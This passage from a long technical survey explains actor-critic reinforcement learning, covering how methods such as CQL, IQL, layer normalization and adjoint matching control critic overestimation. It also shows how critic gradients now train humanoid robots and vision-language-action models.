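Suppose the critic estimates −8 for the recorded torque, and −8 and −5 for two torques that don't appear in the data. Minimizing the penalty pushes the −5 estimate down with a weight of 0.91 and the unrecorded −8 estimate down with a weight of only 0.05, while it pushes the recorded torque's estimate up with a weight of 0.95. The correction thus concentrates on the unrecorded actions that an actor would be most likely to exploit.

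The size of CQL's penalty determines how far its actor can move from the data. A large penalty keeps the critic's peaks close to the recorded actions, while a small one lets the actor follow any slopes that remain in the critic's estimates. The penalty lowers the values of both overrated actions and good actions that nobody tried, because it cannot distinguish between them. With continuous actions, CQL estimates the penalty's sum over actions from sampled torques, so it can miss a narrow false peak.

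Implicit Q-learning (IQL) uses only recorded actions to learn values. It fits a state value V(s) to the critic's estimates at recorded actions, using a squared error that counts more when the estimate is above V(s) than when it is below. The critic's target is r + γV(s′), which contains no action chosen by an actor.

Suppose three torques recorded in similar states have estimated values of −10, −9 and −6. Weighting them equally gives a state value V(s) of −8.3. If errors count nine times as much when the estimate is above V(s), V(s) rises to −6.6. More extreme weights bring it closer to −6, the best recorded estimate, but never beyond it.

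This rule does not determine which actions the actor chooses. Weighted cloning, which IQL normally uses to extract its policy, keeps the actor within the convex hull of the recorded actions. An actor that follows the critic's gradient can leave that hull, as in the comparison by Seohong Park and colleagues.

### Normalization and larger critics

Since about 2023, much of the improvement has come from general neural-network techniques that were not designed to correct overestimation. Layer normalization, for instance, rescales the values in a hidden layer to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

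In the three-sample example, the straight-line critic's estimate rose without limit as the torque increased. Layer normalization prevents this. If a critic's last hidden layer has 256 normalized values, the vector they form has a length of at most 16. If the final weight vector has a length of 2, the estimate must lie between −32 and +32 for every possible torque (ignoring a constant offset and any learned rescaling). The slope within these limits can still be wrong, but the actor cannot raise the estimate without limit by moving farther from the data.

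Nauman and colleagues found that layer normalization reduced overestimation more than the methods designed for that purpose, including taking the minimum of two critics. It was essential on the simulated dog tasks, where soft actor-critic with layer normalization and periodic network resets performed nearly as well as a leading model-based method. Layer normalization did very poorly on Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm manipulation tasks. Spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input, worked better there. *Gauging, Measuring, and Controlling Critic Complexity in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly regularizes the spectrum of the critic's weights.

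Later work also finds that the benefit of layer normalization depends on the task. In *FastDSAC* (2026), removing it caused severe oscillations on HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid has 61 action variables. Removing it made little difference on the paper's other locomotion tasks, and slightly improved performance on one of them.

Rescaling the inputs can matter even more. *NASDAQ* (2026) compares versions of one algorithm with and without observation normalization, which puts all the robot's sensor readings on a common scale. Without the paper's auxiliary training task, normalization raised the return on Humanoid from 4,977 to 9,658 and on a running dog from 56 to 404.

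*Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) builds several of these constraints into a version of soft actor-critic called SimbaV2. SimbaV2 scales its hidden values and weights to a fixed length. Its critic outputs probabilities over a fixed range of returns, so no estimate can fall outside that range. On five standard robot tasks, with TD3's score set to 1, the original soft actor-critic scored 0.93 and SimbaV2 scored 1.62. On seven harder tasks with dogs and humanoids, where the maximum is 1, the original scored 0.14 and SimbaV2 scored 0.73.

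SimbaV2 also learned well with many updates between outcomes, the setting in which earlier critics diverged. Raising the update-to-data ratio from 1 to 2 to 8 improved its average score over 57 tasks from 0.85 to 0.89 to 0.91, without any resets. A variant that kept the same kind of critic output and the scaled rewards but dropped the normalization did not improve at higher ratios. Enlarging the critic from 0.3 million to 17.8 million weights also helped. For fixed data, Lee and colleagues added only a cloning loss and got results competitive with specialized methods. They tracked the size of weights and gradients rather than overestimation, so their experiments show that training is more stable but do not directly show that the actor exploits fewer of the critic's errors.

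The 2018 scores are now mostly of historical interest. The algorithm in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reached 6,901 on Ant, 12,939 on HalfCheetah and 10,223 on Humanoid. It scored 2,692 on Hopper, still below TD3's 3,305, although the simulated tasks have gone through several versions since 2018.

### Whether critics still need the minimum

In some recent ablations, taking the smaller of two estimates still helps even with a distributional critic, which predicts a range of possible returns instead of only their average. Removing the minimum from *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) clearly lowered its performance on three locomotion tasks. *ADDQ* (2025) tested a distributional version of soft actor-critic with a single critic, with two critics but no minimum, and with the minimum. The version with the minimum performed far better than the other two, and the paper's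 own adaptive method did not match it.

By contrast, Nauman and colleagues found that once critics had strong general regularization (layer normalization, spectral normalization or resets), methods aimed specifically at overestimation tended to reduce performance. Taking the minimum of two critics helped on locomotion but significantly hurt performance on Meta-World's manipulation tasks. On one hopping task, no other technique they tried could undo the damage. *Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* also leaves out the minimum and reports strong results on a full series of dog and humanoid tasks. However, its critic takes the policy as an extra input, so the result may not carry over to an ordinary critic.

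These findings are compatible if taking the minimum of the two critics helps mainly when nothing else controls their errors. The TD3 ablation showed that the minimum's value depends on the task, and later work shows that it also depends on the rest of the design. Using the minimum by default may make value estimates needlessly pessimistic when the critic is normalized.

Researchers who keep some pessimism disagree about what it should depend on. Taking the smallest estimate becomes more pessimistic as critics are added. The minimum of two independent estimates averages 0.56 standard deviations below the true value, and the minimum of ten averages 1.5 below it. Cetin and Celiktutan's penalty avoids this by using the average gap between pairs of critics, which extra critics only make more precise.

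Özalp opposes penalizing unfamiliar actions and uses a single distributional critic, with dropout and layer normalization, instead of disagreement between critics. The algorithm subtracts β times the critic's predicted standard deviation σ, which represents randomness in the next step and in the changing targets, not a lack of data. Özalp proves that this prevents overestimation if β is at least the largest σ divided by 2α̃, where α̃ is the effective temperature from the earlier limit on the bias. If σ and α̃ are both 0.1, β must be at least 0.5, which makes the penalty at least 0.05, the largest bias that the earlier limit allowed. Özalp's objection to penalizing unfamiliar actions no longer applies when the data is fixed, because the robot cannot try those actions anyway.

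*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) keeps the minimum of the two critics but penalizes large differences between their estimates. It trains robots against an adversary that disturbs them, which can drive these estimates far apart. The paper notes that the penalty does not force the critics to be equal, so the minimum can still have an effect. But as in the example with two slope errors, the minimum removes only errors the two critics don't share. If the penalty leads both to the same wrong estimate, the second critic no longer protects against it.

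## Where critic gradients train policies in 2026

Most walking robots still learn with PPO. Engineers train a policy on thousands of simulated copies of a robot at once, then transfer it to the real machine. The simulators generate data so quickly that PPO can discard it after each round. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which adapts soft actor-critic to legged robots, describes PPO as the dominant algorithm for this work. But since 2025, critic-gradient methods have trained several humanoid robots faster than PPO, and a few groups now use them on large robot models.

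### Humanoids trained in simulation

FastTD3, the version of TD3 for many parallel simulations, uses very large batches and a distributional critic. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used it to solve a range of HumanoidBench tasks in under three hours on one A100 GPU. Leading algorithms had failed at many HumanoidBench tasks after 48 hours. A real humanoid, the Booster T1, also walked under the control of a FastTD3 policy, with its arms and waist held fixed.

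Later that year, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained policies that controlled every joint of the T1 and of the Unitree G1, another humanoid. Training took 15 minutes on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. They used both FastTD3 and FastSAC, a similarly modified version of soft actor-critic. The simulated robots walked over rough ground while the program shoved them and varied their mass and friction. Both methods learned to walk under these conditions much faster than PPO, which struggled when the shoves came every one to three seconds. They also matched or beat PPO on tasks where the robots copied recorded human movements. A real G1 trained with FastSAC performed a dance lasting more than two minutes.

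Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSAC*, timed another variant of soft actor-critic against PPO on the G1, with the same rewards for both. FlashSAC needed about 20 minutes of training in simulation before the real robot walked stably on flat ground, and PPO needed about 3 hours. For climbing stairs, FlashSAC needed about 4 hours and PPO nearly 20. Across 15 tasks with simpler robots (grippers and four-legged robots), FlashSAC did only slightly better than PPO, although PPO had four times as many simulated steps.

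Kim and colleagues attribute FlashSAC's larger lead over PPO on complex robots to its reuse of old data. In a task where a robot hand turns a cube, the replay buffer covered a much wider range of actions than the final policy produced. But FlashSAC differs from PPO in many ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the action gradient. REPPO also outperformed PPO, even though it discards its data after each round.

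These actors rarely change much before their new actions are tried. FlashSAC makes two updates for every 1,024 new transitions, and FastTD3 makes between two and eight for every 128 to 4,096. In the earlier example of a critic with a false slope, the actor took up to 32 steps before any of them was tested on the joint. Here, at least 16 new transitions arrive for each step, so simulated robots soon try the kinds of action that the critic overrates. The sampled-behavior argument is wrong about a single update of this kind, but it describes training as a whole fairly well.

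The two studies by Seo and colleagues also help clarify when to use the minimum of two critic estimates. FastTD3 generally did better with the minimum when it lacked layer normalization, but both FastTD3 and FastSAC did better with the average when they had it. This agrees with the earlier evidence that the minimum helps mainly when nothing else controls the critic's errors.

Faster training did not remove the work of designing rewards. With a reward function tuned for PPO, PPO produced a natural walk on the G1, but FastTD3 produced a gait with arm movements too abrupt for a real robot. Stronger penalties fixed FastTD3's gait but made the PPO-trained policy walk too slowly. A reward that looks adequate with one algorithm may therefore have flaws that appear only with another.

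Data is hard to collect on physical robots, so reusing it matters more. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) uses soft actor-critic to continue training simulation-trained policies on three real robots: a race car, a robot arm with a camera and a four-legged Unitree Go1.

### Why flow policies are hard to differentiate

Robots that learn from human demonstrations often need a richer policy than a bell curve. If some people steer around an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a single bell curve fitted to both is centered on the obstacle. A flow policy can represent both routes. It starts with random noise and moves it toward an action in about ten steps,

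a ← a + 0.1 · v(s, a, t),

where the network v gives a direction and speed, and t runs from 0 to 1. Diffusion policies also build an action in many small steps.

Improving such a policy directly requires carrying the critic's slope back from the finished action through all ten steps. Each step multiplies the slope by 1 + 0.1·v′, where v′ is the rate at which the velocity changes with the current action. Where the flow separates left from right, v′ can be large. If v′ is 10 at every step, the factor is 2, and the slope that reaches the first step is 2⁹ = 512 times the critic's. If v′ is −9, the factor is 0.1, and only a billionth of the slope reaches the first step. Training also changes the velocity, and therefore the factors, so one bad update can make the next one worse.

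The calculation also takes a lot of compute, because the program has to run backward through the network once per step, and the networks in large robot models have billions of weights. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites both instability and compute as the reasons for avoiding it.

### Giving the slope to a one-step actor

Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, train the flow only to imitate the data and never use the critic to improve it. A second network, the actor μ, turns the same noise z into an action in a single step. It learns to maximize

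Q(s, μ(s,z)) − α · (μ(s,z) − flow(s,z))²,

so the critic's slope has only one step to pass through. On 50 OGBench tasks, this method averaged about 44 percent success. Carrying the slope through every flow step gave 29 percent, choosing the best of several imitated actions gave 30, and weighted cloning gave 16. All four methods used the same architecture.

This actor can choose actions outside the range of the data. If the critic's slope is 4 and α is 10, the actor settles 0.2 away from the flow's output. When the flow outputs a torque of 0.85, the largest in the data, the actor would output 1.05. The penalty depends only on the distance moved, so it is no larger in a region with no recorded actions than in one with many.

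Chae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found signs that this happens in practice. They drew up to 50 actions from a trained Flow Q-Learning actor and applied the one with the highest estimated value. More candidates should help if the estimates are right, but performance fell as the number grew, most likely because some candidates lay outside the data and the critic overrated them.

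Their own method keeps the one-step actor and changes the critic. It uses a flow model, which can compute how dense the data is around any action better than other generative models can. When the density at the actor's action is below a threshold ε, training lowers the critic's estimate with a weight of 1 − density/ε, so the weight grows as the data gets sparser. This raised the average on the same 50 tasks from 43.6 to 60.3, and choosing among 50 candidates no longer reduced performance. The actor can still output an unrecorded action, but if the density estimate is good, the critic's slope there should lead back toward the data.

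### Adjoint matching, step by step

A one-step actor gives up some of the flow's ability to represent complicated behavior. Li and Levine (2026), in *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching*, keep the full flow and use the critic's slope to correct each of its steps. Their method, QAM, works as follows:

1. Train one flow to imitate the recorded actions, and start a second flow that the critic will improve.
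2. For a stored state, generate an action with the second flow, adding noise at each step.
3. Compute the critic's slope at the finished action.
4. Carry that slope back through the steps, using the derivatives of the imitation flow. Call the result at time t g(t).
5. Train the second flow's velocity at time t toward the imitation flow's velocity plus g(t) · (1 − t)/t.

Step 4 still needs a backward pass, but that pass goes through a flow that the critic does not alter. So a steep velocity in the flow being trained cannot amplify that flow's updates.

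If training succeeds completely, the new policy is proportional to

π_data(a|s) · exp(τ · Q(s,a)),

where τ sets the critic's influence. This is soft actor-critic's target multiplied by the density of the recorded behavior. Suppose a torque of 0.85 is a tenth as common in the data as 0.5, but the critic rates it 3 points higher. With τ at 1, the new policy makes it about twice as likely as 0.5. A torque of 1.7 that is a million times rarer than 0.5 would need a lead of about 14 points just to draw level.

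QAM's actor therefore has great difficulty choosing actions outside the data, even when the critic is right. A flow that starts from Gaussian noise gives every action some density, so a high enough estimate from the critic could in principle overcome the constraint, whether or not the estimate is accurate. Li and Levine acknowledge that QAM struggles when the best actions are extremely rare in the data. Their variant, QAM-EDIT, adds a second actor that can change each component of the flow's action by a limited amount.

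They compared these methods on 50 OGBench tasks with 12 random seeds. The task mix was harder than in *Flow Q-Learning*. Some of the average scores were:

| Method | Use of the critic | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FAWAC | Weights for cloning a flow policy | 8 |
| FBRAC | Slope carried through every flow step | 11 |
| BAM | The same, with a loss closer to QAM's | 35 |
| Flow Q-Learning | Slope for a one-step actor | 36 |
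| ReBRAC | Slope for a Gaussian actor with a cloning term | 40 |
| QAM | Slope converted into a target for each step | 44 |
| QAM-EDIT | QAM plus limited edits | 46 |

FAWAC has the same ideal policy as QAM but does not use the critic's slope, so the 36-point gap between them is strong evidence that the slope is useful for flow policies. BAM, one of the two backpropagation methods, did about as well as Flow Q-Learning, even though such methods are usually considered unstable. Li and Levine conclude that differentiating through every step can work but is sensitive to the details.

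Allowing edits that depart from the data had mixed effects. It raised the score from 0 to 39 on one group of puzzles but cut it from 18 to almost 0 in the largest maze for a four-legged robot.

In *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching*, Dong, Yoon and colleagues (2026) simplify step 4 by multiplying the critic's slope by t and using the result at each step, without differentiating the flow. This worked poorly on manipulation tasks until they also trained the critic to lower its estimate for the actor's action relative to the recorded one. Training the critic only on recorded actions, as implicit Q-learning does, barely helped. The complete method, SQAM, averaged 75 percent success on the same 10 groups of tasks, compared with 68 percent for the best earlier method. It was clearly ahead on the four hardest groups but behind on two others.

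Dong and colleagues suggest that the critic may now limit these methods more than the policy update does. The 2024 comparison with frozen critics emphasized the policy update, but it used simpler actors. Absolute scores are also hard to compare between papers. For example, QAM averaged 44 in its own paper but 35 when Dong and colleagues reran it.

### Large robot models

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Some VLAs are trained with critic gradients, but other updates are more common. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that policy-gradient methods such as PPO are the most common choice for tuning VLAs through interaction.

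PPO's need for fresh data is a serious drawback on real hardware, so *WCM* (2026) avoids PPO and uses two imitation-based methods that had gained a following, weighted cloning and RECAP. RECAP, developed by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, estimates the advantage of each recorded action and gives the model that estimate as an extra input while it learns to imitate the data. The model can then generate the kind of action that had a high advantage, without ever following the critic's slope. *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) used RECAP to train a model that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

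The same company uses critic gradients on a smaller scale. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) freezes the VLA and trains a small actor and critic beside it, using a method based on TD3. The actor receives the VLA's proposed movement and learns to raise the critic's estimate while staying close to that proposal. Within a few hours of practice on real robots, success at a difficult screw-insertion task rose from 20 to 65 percent. On some tasks, the robot became faster than a person operating it by remote control, so the actor improved on the demonstrations. But Xu and colleagues describe the process as local refinement, and the penalty for departing from the VLA's proposal makes a completely different strategy unlikely.

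The largest direct use so far is on a fleet of 16 two-armed robots. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used QAM to update a VLA's flow policy from the fleet's successes, failures and occasional human corrections. One policy learned eight tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea, and averaged a 95 percent success rate. Some tasks took three to five minutes and gave a reward only at the end. The critic's targets used only recorded actions, but the policy update followed the critic's gradient at actions the flow policy had just generated.

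Dong and colleagues also tested SQAM on a VLA that controls a two-armed robot with dexterous hands. Each method had 30 attempts per task:

| Task | Supervised training | SQAM on fixed data | SQAM after further practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a plastic bag | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Put a straw in a cup | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| Put fruit in a pot and close the lid | 4 | 8 | 13 |

The middle column matters most for the sampled-behavior argument because it shows improvement before the robot had tried any of the new policy's actions. However, the trials measured success, not how far the policy's actions were from the data, so SQAM may have improved mainly by choosing better among movements that people had already demonstrated.

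### Why language models mostly use score-function updates

A flow policy outputs numbers that a program can increase slightly, but a language model chooses tokens, which are words or pieces of words. There is no slope to follow between one possible token and another, just as there is none between the buttons of a game controller.

Most published reinforcement learning for language models uses score-function updates. DeepSeek, for example, used GRPO to train R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. The language-model studies in earlier sections also start from REINFORCE, PPO or GRPO. Companies disclose little about how they train their strongest models, so their methods could differ from the published ones.

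One way to create a slope is to replace the choice of a single token with a blend of tokens. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, so a program can feed the critic a mix such as 60 percent "left" and 40 percent "right". But the critic has learned only from whole tokens. If it gives "left" a value of 1 and "right" a value of 2, it could still give the blend a value of 5. The actor would then move toward a blend that it cannot output, and when it had to pick a token, it would get 1 or 2. This is another case of extrapolation error, and most blends can never be tested because the actor can output only whole tokens.

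The discrete version of soft actor-critic sums over every action, so a critic could use the same sum to influence unsampled tokens without a gradient with respect to the action. But a vocabulary can contain 100,000 tokens or more, and the critic would need useful estimates for all of them at every position, even though nearly all would have no recorded outcome.

Critic gradients could become common in language models only if the models made some of their decisions in continuous form, for instance by passing lists of numbers between reasoning steps instead of words. Training through a differentiable reward model, which uses a similar gradient path, would have the same requirement. The critic would also have to be accurate for lists of numbers that the model had not yet produced. And the method would have to work better than generating many complete answers and checking each one with a program,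 which is easy to do for mathematics problems. A critic's estimates are much more useful in robotics, where a bad attempt can damage the robot's gripper.
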